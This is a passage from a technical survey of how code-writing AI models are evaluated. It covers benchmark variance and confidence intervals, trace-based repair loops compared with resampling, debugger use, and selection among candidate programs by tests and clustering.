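Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with unlimited memory and processing power than with each task's recommended amounts strictly enforced. Up to about three times those amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that were otherwise impossible, such as installing large software packages. On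 a set of SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Confidence intervals

Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 tasks, a score of 60%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that the benchmark could have included. For a score *s* on *n* tasks, the standard error is

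√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ) = √( 0.6 × 0.4 / 500 ) ≈ 0.022

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 55.7% to 64.3%. This may be too narrow if the tasks come in related groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Tasks from one software project, such as the many Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, may be related in the same way.

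The interval is also calculated as if every verdict were correct. With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, the true success rate is 53.3%, which is outside the interval. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this error. Applying the correction to both ends of the interval gives 47.6% to 59.1%, but this still treats *a* and *b* as known exactly.

Comparing two models on the same tasks measures the difference between them more precisely. Suppose a second model solves 315 of the 500, a lead of 3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of 6 points on that lead, so the lead could easily be luck. But if the models agree on 455 tasks, and the second model solves 30 of the other 45 while the first solves 15, the standard error of the difference is √( (0.09 − 0.03²) / 500 ), or about 0.013, and the margin shrinks to 2.6 points. The second model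 is probably better, though a few faulty tests among those 45 tasks could reverse the result.

The score from a single run depends partly on chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to zero did not make the results repeatable. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged, and only one solved the task. They calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

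Repeated runs cannot make up for having too few tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 500 such tasks, the margin of error is 4.4 points for one run and cannot fall below 2.5 points, however many runs are added. Many published intervals leave out this uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Those in BC-Bench and *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark for software that runs AI models, cover only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, as both papers say. SWE-Serve also multiplies the standard error from three runs by 1.96. The usual multiplier for three runs is 4.30, so its intervals are less than half as wide as they should be.

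### What a report should state

A score means little without the conditions that produced it. The most important ones are these:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attempts allowed, and how the final program was chosen | DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt and 52.9% at least once in five |
| Feedback after each attempt | Detailed feedback can reveal the hidden answers |
| Tests visible to the model | Even old tests left in a repository can raise scores |
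| Internet access | Dan and colleagues found copied solutions on 351 tasks |
| Limits on time, memory and processing power | Limits on memory and processing power alone moved a Terminal-Bench score by 6 points |
| Results of any audit | Faulty tests can change both scores and rankings |

Time limits can greatly affect scores on contest problems. Chen and colleagues stopped each program after 3 seconds. On interview-level APPS problems, Codex's success rate after filtering on the public examples was 2.64%, but it would have been 5.78% if they had accepted programs that failed only by timing out.

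The audit results should include the measured values of *a* and *b*, with the number of programs checked. Failures of the grading software need a separate count. Tuzikov leaves them out of his success rates but always reports how many there were, so that readers know if the score covers fewer tasks. Ganhotra also asks for a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark, if it has one, and wants companies to meet the same standard for their private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without describing the tasks or how they were checked.

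## Giving the model error messages and execution traces to repair its code

A failed run produces more information than a pass/fail score, and a model can use it to correct the program. In a repair loop, software runs the model's program on the visible tests, returns a description of the failure, and prompts the model for a new version. The loop stops when the program passes or the model runs out of attempts.

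The description can have four levels of detail. The table shows them for `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which crashes on [7] and gives a wrong answer on [4, 4, 1].

| Feedback | On [7] | On [4, 4, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail | Fail |
| Error message | IndexError at the line `return sorted(xs)[-2]` | AssertionError at a line in the test |
| Actual and expected output | No output, expected None | 4, expected 1 |
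| Execution trace | sorted(xs) is [7], then the error | sorted(xs) is [1, 4, 4], then the program returns 4 |

A hidden test should return only the verdict, because a model could use more detailed feedback to collect the answers. The other three levels of feedback therefore need visible tests.

Instead of repairing a failed program, the model can discard it and write a new one from the task statement, which researchers call resampling. Some of the new programs will pass without any feedback, so a repair method is useful only if it solves more tasks than resampling does with the same compute. Many published evaluations omit this comparison.

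### Recording a trace

Python's `sys.settrace` function lets a programmer run their own code each time the interpreter reaches a new line. That code can copy the values of all the variables, and comparing two consecutive copies shows what the line between them changed.

The one-line program is too short to show much of this. Here is a longer wrong program, with its trace on [4, 4, 1] written in as comments:

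```python
def second_largest(xs):                     # xs = [4, 4, 1]
    best = second = None                    # best = None, second = None
    for x in xs:                            # x = 4, 4, 1
        if best is None or x > best:        # true on pass 1
            second = best                   # second = None
            best = x                        # best = 4
        elif second is None or x > second:  # true on pass 2
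            second = x                      # second = 4
    return second                           # returns 4
```

The program passes both public examples and the hidden test [7]. The comments show where it goes wrong on [4, 4, 1]. On the second pass, `best` is already 4, and the program stores another 4 as the second-largest value. The `elif` line also has to check that `x` is smaller than `best`.

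The comments follow the style used in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026). A loop that runs thousands of times would produce thousands of values, so Adnan and Kuhn shorten the trace. They keep only the first four and last two values of any sequence longer than six. They also cut each value at 40 characters and the whole trace at 6,000.

In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) kept the trace separate from the program, as a log with one entry per event. Some logs had more than 10,000 entries. They cut long prompts at 200 lines, which removed part of the trace in almost 10% of the prompts for one dataset. They also tried having GPT-4 write a shorter version of each log, which requires an extra model call.

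### Why a wrong answer reveals less than a crash

A fault in a program causes a visible failure in three stages. The program executes the faulty line, the line gives a variable a wrong value, and the wrong value reaches the output. A crash usually happens at the second stage, so the error message gives a line close to the fault. A test detects a wrong answer only after the third stage, when it compares the output with the right answer. The error message then gives the line of that comparison in the test, wherever the fault is.

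Adnan and Kuhn express this difference in bits. Let *L* be the faulty line, which the model has to find. If the program has 32 lines and each is equally likely to be faulty, the uncertainty about *L* is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The mutual information *I*(*L*; feedback) is the number of bits by which the feedback reduces this uncertainty on average. The output is the last value in the trace, and the verdict comes from comparing the output with the right answer. Each can be computed from the one before, and a computation cannot add information about *L*, so

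*I*(*L*; verdict) ≤ *I*(*L*; output) ≤ *I*(*L*; trace)

A pass-or-fail verdict gives the model at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If 1,000 edits to the program are equally likely to be the right one, finding it takes about 10 bits. A model that tries one edit and learns that it failed has ruled out only that edit, which reduces the uncertainty by about 0.0014 bits.

The inequality limits what the feedback could reveal, but a model may not manage to use what it does reveal. A long trace can make the one value that matters hard to find among hundreds of irrelevant ones. A trace also records what the program did, not what it should have done, so if the model has misread the task or chosen the wrong algorithm, no line in the trace looks wrong.

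Traces have another limit, which the inequality doesn't show. For an ordinary program without randomness, the code and the input already determine the trace. A perfect reader could work out every value without running the program, so a trace would add no information. A trace helps a real model because the model can read the values instead of calculating them. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of a model that predicts each step of a run correctly 98% of the time, which would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. On this view, traces should help a model less as it gets better at predicting what code does.

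### Self-Debugging, LDB and NExT

In Self-Debugging (2023), the best-known early repair loop, the model gets the results of running its program, explains the program in words, and then revises it. Haque and colleagues adapted the idea by asking the model to write out the execution trace it expected. This version had the lowest share of correct fixes in five of the six combinations of model and dataset they tried, probably because many of the expected traces were wrong.

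LDB (2024) records the real values of variables as the program runs. It divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from beginning to end without branching. It gives the model the variables' values before and after each block and prompts it to judge whether the block worked correctly. In the program above, a model should be able to identify that the block containing `second = x` stores a 4 when the largest value is already 4.

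NExT, also from 2024, writes the values into the program as comments and trains the model to reason about them. Adnan and Kuhn use a similar format, but their models had no special training with it.

It is unclear how much the extra detail in execution traces helps. PyCapsule, a repair loop that gives the model only a tidied error message, solved 85.2% of HumanEval, while LDB, which uses execution traces, solved 82.9% with the same model. Adnan and Kuhn, who helped build PyCapsule, note that these figures do not come from a controlled comparison.

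### Models that predict what code does

CRUXEval's output test measures how well a model can predict what a Python function returns for a given input without seeing an execution trace. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier models predicted 46% to 81% of the outputs correctly and recent reasoning models 93% to 98%. The functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, so a high score shows that a model can follow a short run.

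One way to improve this ability is to train on traces. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) traced more than 120 million Python functions to train Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. Each trace alternates between the values of the variables and the next line to run, leaving out values that have not changed. The model learns to continue the trace by predicting which line comes next and what that line does. It scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output test and, when it could choose among several patches, 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench score does not show what the traces contributed, because the model had other training too, including practice in repositories and reinforcement learning.

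*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where these predictions fail. The model scored 85.0% on CRUXEval when it wrote out full traces, and it is unclear why this differs from Meta's figure. Text values accounted for 73% of the wrong answers but only 46% of the outputs. Rahmani attributes this to the way the model splits text into tokens. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so the model fails to find it.

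The model also struggled with long runs. Rahmani gave it programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When he supplied the correct next line at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. So it could usually work out the effect of a correct line, and its errors came mainly from writing down lines that were not in the program.

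Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, extended tracing to 14 programming languages. A language model added print statements at 15 to 25 points in each program to show the program's state. They ran every program three times and discarded about 75% because the trace was empty or changed between runs, which left 1.3 million programs. They used the same method to build a test called TraceEval, in which a model must predict everything a program prints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, predicted 5.6% of these traces exactly.

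That result is compatible with the very different scores of 93% to 98% on CRUXEval, because TraceEval is a harder test. Its traces can run to 300 lines, and a single wrong line counts as a failure. A model that gets 99% of lines right would complete a 100-line trace without error only 37% of the time. TraceEval also includes only the 75 hardest suitable programs in each language, based on weaker models' scores. Current models evidently follow short runs very well but are much less reliable on long ones. A recorded trace should therefore be most useful for a long run, although long traces are also the hardest to read.

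### Traces against fresh attempts

Adnan and Kuhn's study of November 2026 is the most direct test of whether traces are worth using. It tested four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. The largest benchmark, BigCodeBench, has 1,140 practical Python tasks.

Each model first wrote a program for every task and had up to five attempts to repair it, using error messages that included the actual and expected output. Most of what was left unsolved ended in a wrong answer, not a crash: 79% on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all of it on HumanEval. Adnan and Kuhn kept these tasks and gave each model another six calls per task, which it used in one of three ways:

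- Resampling: six new programs, with no feedback.
- One trace: a new program and up to five repairs, each with a trace of the first failing test.
- All traces: the same, but with a trace of every failing visible test.

The table adds up the results for the four models, so a task that all four failed counts four times.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Resampling | One trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
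| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.7%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

The paper's abstract and conclusion give 26.7% for one trace on BigCodeBench, but 29.5% is almost certainly right. The counts for the four models add up to 299, which matches the paper's overall accuracy figures. The combined rate also cannot be 26.7%, because the lowest rate for any single model was 27.1%.

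Resampling did surprisingly well, solving more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench tasks that the same models had failed to solve with five repairs. This suggests that the first loop had often wasted its attempts on a poor starting program. Repair with one trace still solved 72 more tasks than resampling and did better for all four models, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, even though each set-up ran only once. Over the whole benchmark, the gain over resampling is modest, from 76.8% to 78.4% of tasks solved.

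The lead of one trace over resampling also grew with the size of the model. Resampling solved 26% of the previously unsolved tasks for the smallest model and 16% for the largest, while giving the model one trace solved 29% and 27%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a stronger model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it gets new information.

The BigCodeBench result may overstate how much traces help, for two reasons. First, all of the benchmark's tests were visible, so the programs were repaired and graded using the same tests. Some of the 299 programs may have overfitted to those tests, and the study had no held-out tests to check this. Second, repairs and fresh attempts were given the same number of calls but not the same number of tokens. A repair prompt contains the failed program and its trace, while a fresh attempt needs only the task statement, so the tokens used for repair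 would have been enough for more than six fresh attempts.

LiveCodeBench does have hidden tests, and resampling was ahead there, though by too little to rule out chance (*p* = 0.31). This is partly because, on 27.8% of the unsolved tasks, the original loop's program passed the public tests and failed only hidden ones, for which no trace was available. But traces did not help with the public tests either. With one trace, the models passed all the public tests on 28.5% of the tasks, practically the same as the original loop. Adnan and Kuhn think that programs for contest problems fail mostly because the model has chosen the wrong algorithm or misread a constraint, and a trace cannot correct either mistake. They did not examine the failures to confirm this, but it is consistent with what a trace can show.

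Traces made the models more likely to change their programs. On BigCodeBench, the models resubmitted exactly the same program in 28% of the original repair attempts, but in only 8% of attempts with one trace. The share of attempts that led to more passing tests rose only from 13% to 17%, so the new edits often brought no improvement.

Giving the model a single trace worked better overall than giving it all traces on every benchmark, although not for every model. It also used fewer tokens. A longer prompt saves tokens overall only if it reduces the number of calls enough. If each call uses 1.2 times as many tokens, the loop has to finish in about 17% fewer calls to use the same total. One trace used 3.9% fewer tokens than the original loop on BigCodeBench and 16.7% more on LiveCodeBench, while all traces used more on every benchmark.

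### Three other studies and their budgets

Haque and colleagues tested whether execution traces helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair three sets of faulty programs. Adding the trace to a prompt that contained only the failing test and its error clearly helped in two of the six combinations of model and program set, both with GPT-4. On student programs, it lowered GPT-4's share of correct fixes from 79.1% to 73.7%. Writing the trace into the program as comments, as Adnan and Kuhn later did, was no better overall than keeping it separate. Traces shortened by GPT-4 gave more consistent results.

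In two of the three datasets, the failed fixes had longer traces than the successful ones. This could mean that long traces make a model worse at repair, but harder programs also tend to have longer traces. The study gave each prompt one attempt, but the trace prompts were longer, and the study did not compare the results with resampling.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, compared several trace formats, including that of NExT. They first used traces to train three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to repair code. Only one format, a description of the run in ordinary language, improved repair in all three models, by at most 1.4 percentage points. They then gave traces to seven models in a repair loop and in a procedure that picks the best of 16 programs. The trace did not help in well over half of the 56 comparisons.

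The second result is weaker than it sounds because in eight of the comparisons the model solved every problem without a trace, so a trace could not have improved its score. The test set also appears, from the percentages, to have had only 26 problems, so one problem would be worth almost 4 percentage points. Every trace format had the same budget, but the repair loop could generate more programs than the best-of-16 procedure, so the study does not show whether repair beats resampling.

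The most favourable results come from *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the work between three agents. The first adds print statements to the failed program, the second uses their output to work out the cause of the failure, and the third edits the code. The system also keeps a record of failed repairs and returns to an earlier version if an edit makes things worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 89.0% of BigCodeBench, against 78.1% for Self-Debugging. Without the agent that adds print statements, it solved 78.5%, so the traces, or at least the extra step that produces them, account for most of its lead.

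Huang and colleagues compared TraceCoder with resampling. On ClassEval, where a model has to write a whole class (a group of related functions), TraceCoder solved 82% of the tasks with Gemini. Six fresh attempts solved 54%, and 15 attempts, which used about as many tokens as TraceCoder, solved 58%. This token comparison is stricter than Adnan and Kuhn's.

But TraceCoder's developers did not compare it with resampling on BigCodeBench, where they had measured the effect of removing the traces. Its gain over resampling on ClassEval may therefore have come from the traces or from other parts of the system. They also describe their model settings as deterministic. If they kept these settings for the fresh attempts, the programs would have been unusually alike, and resampling would have looked worse than it is. The tests that guided the repairs also decided the grade, as in Adnan and Kuhn's BigCodeBench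 runs. The gain varied by model too. With Qwen-Plus, TraceCoder beat Self-Debugging on BigCodeBench by only one point.

### Debuggers and newer models

All of these studies used small models or ones that were old by late 2026. Tests of newer models mostly use a debugger, which lets an agent pause a running program, read the value of any variable, and then continue one line at a time. The agent can therefore choose what to look at, whereas a ready-made trace contains whatever the software recorded.

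Early attempts went badly. *debug-gym* (2025), which presents software for testing agents with a debugger, acknowledges that its own approach struggled. Daxerer and colleagues report that in those tests, access to Python's debugger, pdb, led GPT-4o to fix fewer bugs but helped reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix more.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, compared two versions of an agent on SWE-bench Verified, one with a shell that could run any command and one with pdb instead. They used two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, and ran each version three times. With the shell, both models solved 56.7% of the tasks on average. With pdb, GPT-OSS solved 40.3% and Nemotron 49.6%.

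In any single pair of runs, the pdb agent solved some tasks that the shell agent did not, which made it look as if the two tools suited different bugs. To check this, Magnuson and colleagues extended pass@k to pairs of different agents. If one agent solves a task in *c* of three runs and the other in *d*, the chance that at least one run in a mixed pair succeeds is

1 − (3 − *c*)(3 − *d*) / 9

For GPT-OSS, one debugger run paired with one shell run solved 60.0% of the tasks on average, while two shell runs solved 64.7%. For Nemotron, the figures were 60.3% and 62.7%. Most of the debugger's apparent special strength was ordinary variation between runs.

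This shows only that pdb was a worse way for these models to get information about a run, not that the information is useless, because an agent with a shell can add print statements and see the same values. One likely reason is that the models had far more practice with shells. In early runs, the pdb agent often edited files without looking at any values, so the researchers blocked editing until it had used the debugger at least once.

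Daxerer and colleagues tested current models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They planted 610 single-line faults in short solutions to LeetCode problems and asked each model to find the faulty line from the problem description and the code. They also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, partly so that they would look less like the training data. The table gives the percentage of faults found in the rewritten programs.

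| Model | Code only | Tools available | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

The models found nearly every fault without running the code, as one would expect if traces mainly save a model from predicting what code does. Running the code did correct some misreadings. One kind of rewriting added double negations to conditions, and Luna and Qwen often mistook these for the fault. Running the code shows that these conditions work properly.

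Telling the models to use the tools multiplied the number of tokens by 15 to 27. When the models could choose, they used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol and Qwen usually ran a short script instead, while Luna mostly used no tool. Their accuracy was almost as high as when they were told to use the tools.

A model that can find a fault may still fail to repair it, and real software is longer and less precisely specified than a LeetCode problem. Daxerer and colleagues cite one earlier experiment on repair, in which models fixed deliberately obscured LeetCode programs. Being able to run and debug the code raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.6 from 78.0% to 94.8%, but that of GPT-5.4 only from 91.3% to 91.7%. The more accurate model therefore gained less, whereas Adnan and Kuhn found that traces had their largest lead with the biggest model. Both results can be true,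 because Adnan and Kuhn measured the lead over resampling on tasks that each model had already failed repeatedly, while GPT-5.4 could repair many of the obscured programs straight away. Neither study compares traces with resampling on a frontier model, so it remains unknown whether traces would help such a model with the tasks it repeatedly fails.

For current agents, finding out that a bug exists may be a bigger obstacle than locating it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) contains 200 tasks that require an agent to remove bugs from a web application. Five agents received detailed descriptions of the bugs, and each passed about 96% of the tasks. The best of the 15 agents that had to discover the bugs themselves passed 59.0%. A repair loop starts from a known failure, so better traces would not help an agent whose tests miss the bug.

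## Using tests to choose among many candidate programs

Fresh attempts are a serious rival to repair, but only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A user with 100 candidate programs has no hidden tests to check them against and usually has to pick one. Most selection methods are versions of the same procedure:

1. Sample many programs for the task.
2. Run them on the public examples and discard those that fail.
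3. Run the rest on new inputs and group the programs that give the same outputs.
4. Submit a program from the largest group. If the rules allow more submissions, take one from each of the next largest groups.

The third step doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only compares programs with each other. The fourth step relies on correct programs all behaving alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways.

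This does not always hold. In the earlier example, two correct programs and ten copies of `sorted(xs)[-2]` survived the public examples. The input [4, 4, 1] separates the two groups, but the larger group is wrong. A user who submits one program from that group would certainly fail, while a random pick from all twelve could succeed. With two submissions, the user would certainly succeed by submitting one program from each group.

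### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode, which competed in programming contests in 2021, applied this procedure to up to a million sampled programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. Li and colleagues put randomly chosen topics and difficulty ratings in the prompts to make the programs more varied.

The public examples removed about 99% of the programs. On roughly a tenth of the problems no program passed, but on many others tens of thousands did. A second model, trained to write test inputs from problem statements, generated the inputs used to group the remaining programs by behavior. Some of these inputs broke the problem's constraints, but even an invalid input can show that two programs behave differently. AlphaCode then submitted at most ten programs, one from each group, starting with the largest group.

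Without the filter, drawing more samples hardly improved the results. Grouping helped less than the filter, and only with many samples. For a model with one billion parameters, grouping raised the share of problems solved from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million samples per problem. With 1,000 samples, it made no real difference (12.2% solved, against 12.4% without it), which makes sense because fewer than ten of them typically passed the examples, so AlphaCode could submit them all.

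In ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants. The contest's own tests checked whether any of its ten submissions was right, an advantage that most users lack.

### CodeT: programs and tests that vouch for each other

AlphaCode generated test inputs without expected outputs. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the model write both. For each HumanEval problem, a Codex model wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests, with the public examples removed from its prompt.

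Some of these tests are wrong, so CodeT does not require a program to pass them all. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in the group by the number of tests they pass. The group with the highest score wins. Suppose a model has written six programs and five tests for the second-largest problem, and the fourth test is wrong:

| Test | Correct programs (3) | `sorted(xs)[-2]` (2) | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` (1) |
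|---|---|---|---|
| [8, 6] gives 6 | pass | pass | pass |
| [5, 9, 7] gives 7 | pass | pass | pass |
| [4, 4, 1] gives 1 | pass | fail | pass |
| [4, 4, 1] gives 4 | fail | pass | fail |
| [2, 2] gives None | pass | fail | fail |
| Score | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The correct group wins despite the wrong test. Suppose instead that the model tends to overlook the word "distinct", and writes four copies of `sorted(xs)[-2]` and only two correct programs. The wrong group then scores 12 and the correct group scores 8. If the model makes the same mistake in the last test and writes that [2, 2] gives 2, the scores are 16 and 6.

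The CodeT paper describes a case where its scoring method ranked wrong programs above correct ones. One HumanEval problem asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 generated tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474 (3 × 158). Counting only the tests would have selected the correct programs here, but on another problem it would have selected 30 wrong programs that passed 226 tests over 61 correct ones that passed 218.

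With the strongest Codex model, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, as AlphaCode did, raised it to 55.1%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, CodeT raised the share only from 0.7% to 2.1%. With a weaker Codex model, CodeT chose from the wrong group on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written a correct program. The researchers attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested special cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

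### The ceiling on picking a program that passes

Suppose a user submits the first program that passes a fixed set of tests. On a given task, each sample is correct with probability *c* and wrong but passing with probability *f*. Correct programs always pass, so the tests reject a sample with probability 1 − *c* − *f*. The first passing program is correct if the first sample is correct, or if the tests reject the first and the second is correct, and so on:

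*c* + (1 − *c* − *f*)*c* + (1 − *c* − *f*)²*c* + … = *c* / (*c* + *f*)

If the user gives up after *N* samples, the chance of having submitted a correct program is

[*c* / (*c* + *f*)] × [1 − (1 − *c* − *f*)^*N*]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version and shows that the formula also applies when the user draws all *N* samples and picks at random among those that pass. With *c* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02, the results are:

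| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 71% |

Generating more samples makes it nearly certain that at least one program is correct, but the submitted program is correct at most about 71% of the time. A stronger model that succeeds on 75% of single tries therefore does better, however many programs the weaker model writes. If the tests also reject half of the correct programs, as faulty generated tests might, *c* in the formula drops to 0.025 and the maximum success rate drops to 56%.

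Grouping can exceed this ceiling because it uses more than the verdicts. In the example, five of every seven passing programs are correct, so with enough samples they form the largest group and the user will almost always choose correctly. But on a task where one wrong behaviour is more common than the correct one, more samples make a wrong choice more likely, and eventually almost certain.

### When a false pass has a cost

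In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the highest accuracy real models could reach with unlimited samples. They filtered programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, then checked the programs that passed against the enlarged suites. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The accuracy limit was the share of programs passing the original tests that also passed the enlarged suite.

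Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Even with unlimited samples, several models could not match a single try by GPT-4o. Wrong programs passed mostly on tasks with poor tests, but many tasks had this problem. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. He presents his result as a replication of their 2024 result, though it looks like the opposite. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two results can both be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even if more of them pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time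 and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 3%.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a false pass does harm, such as by putting a bug into a product. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a false pass. On a single task, each further attempt is worth *c* minus *f* times the penalty on average, where *c* is the chance that the attempt produces a correct program that passes and *f* is the chance of a false pass. If *c* is 0.05 and *f* is 0.02, a penalty of 2 makes each attempt worth +0.01, so the user should keep sampling until a program passes. With a penalty of 4, each attempt is worth −0.03, so the user should not start.

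In practice the best number of attempts lies somewhere between, because tasks differ in difficulty and the user doesn't know which kind they have. The researchers' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows how this works:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 58% | 42% |
| Samples that are correct (*c*) | 87% | 13% |
| Samples that are wrong but pass (*f*) | 3% | 22% |
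| Passing samples that are correct | 96% | 37% |

If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A second rejection raises it to 97%. With a penalty of 1, a second attempt is therefore worthwhile but not a third.

In the experiment with real programs, the best number of attempts at a penalty of 4 was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At lower penalties, the best number varied more, and some models benefited from many more attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics when human experts checked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed, the more of its accepted answers were wrong.

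These results depend on HumanEval's small original test suites and on models from 2024 or earlier. Stroebl and colleagues did not study model-written test suites, though they thought these could worsen the problem by rejecting correct programs.

### How far better tests help

Better tests can raise the ceiling, which depends only on the ratio of *f* to *c*. In the example, catching one in six of the false passes raises it from 71% to 75%, and catching nine in ten raises it to 96%. But the stronger model can use better tests too, and a weaker model needs stricter tests to reach the same ceiling. If only one program in 1,000 is correct, a 75% ceiling requires that no more than one in 3,000 be a false pass.

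Xie and colleagues showed that coding agents can now write tests that catch most false passes, but the expected outputs came from accepted human solutions, which nobody has for a new problem. Without a trusted solution, the best method on Luo and colleagues' difficult set caught only about 36% of the wrong programs. If the tests in the example caught wrong programs at that rate and rejected no correct ones, the ceiling would be about 80%. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement as CodeT to discard doubtful tests when there is no trusted solution. This should remove random errors, but probably not errors caused by a misunderstanding that the programs share.

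Even with newer models, selection methods still miss some correct programs. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested selection with seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*. On LiveCodeBench, a single program was correct 56.5% of the time on average. Using CodeT to choose among ten programs raised this to 61.1%, while picking a correct program whenever the ten included one would have reached 70.4%.

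Their own method reached 64.7%. It discards programs that fail the public examples, then uses a tool that searches for an input on which two programs behave differently. If the tool finds no such input within a time limit, the programs go into the same group. Without the public examples, the method scored 4.0 points lower, about the same as CodeT, so the examples account for most of its gain. They also reduced the number of cases in which most programs in the largest group were wrong, from 151 to 78. A few reliable tests from outside the model can therefore help more than a more thorough comparison of the model's programs.

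Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write better tests in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*. At first, a test earned a reward if a trusted solution passed it. Later, a particular wrong program also had to fail it. The table shows the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved when choosing among 16 programs on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench.

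| | TACO, before training | TACO, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 14.4 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| Chosen with the model's own tests | 18.7 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 48.8 |
| Chosen with its own and public tests | 26.0 | 39.4 | 46.2 | 54.8 |

Using the model's own tests to choose among candidate programs added 4 points before training and 11 afterwards on TACO, whose problems also supplied the training data. On LiveCodeBench, it added 14 points before training and 12 afterwards, so the improvement from training there came from writing better programs.

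Xu and colleagues also derived a bound that seems to remove the ceiling. Let δ be the probability that a generated test exposes a given wrong program while giving the right answer, and α the probability that its answer is wrong. If there are *N* candidates, at least one of them correct, and the user picks the one that passes the most of *K* tests, the chance of picking a wrong program is at most

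(*N* − 1) exp(−*K*(δ − α)² / 2)

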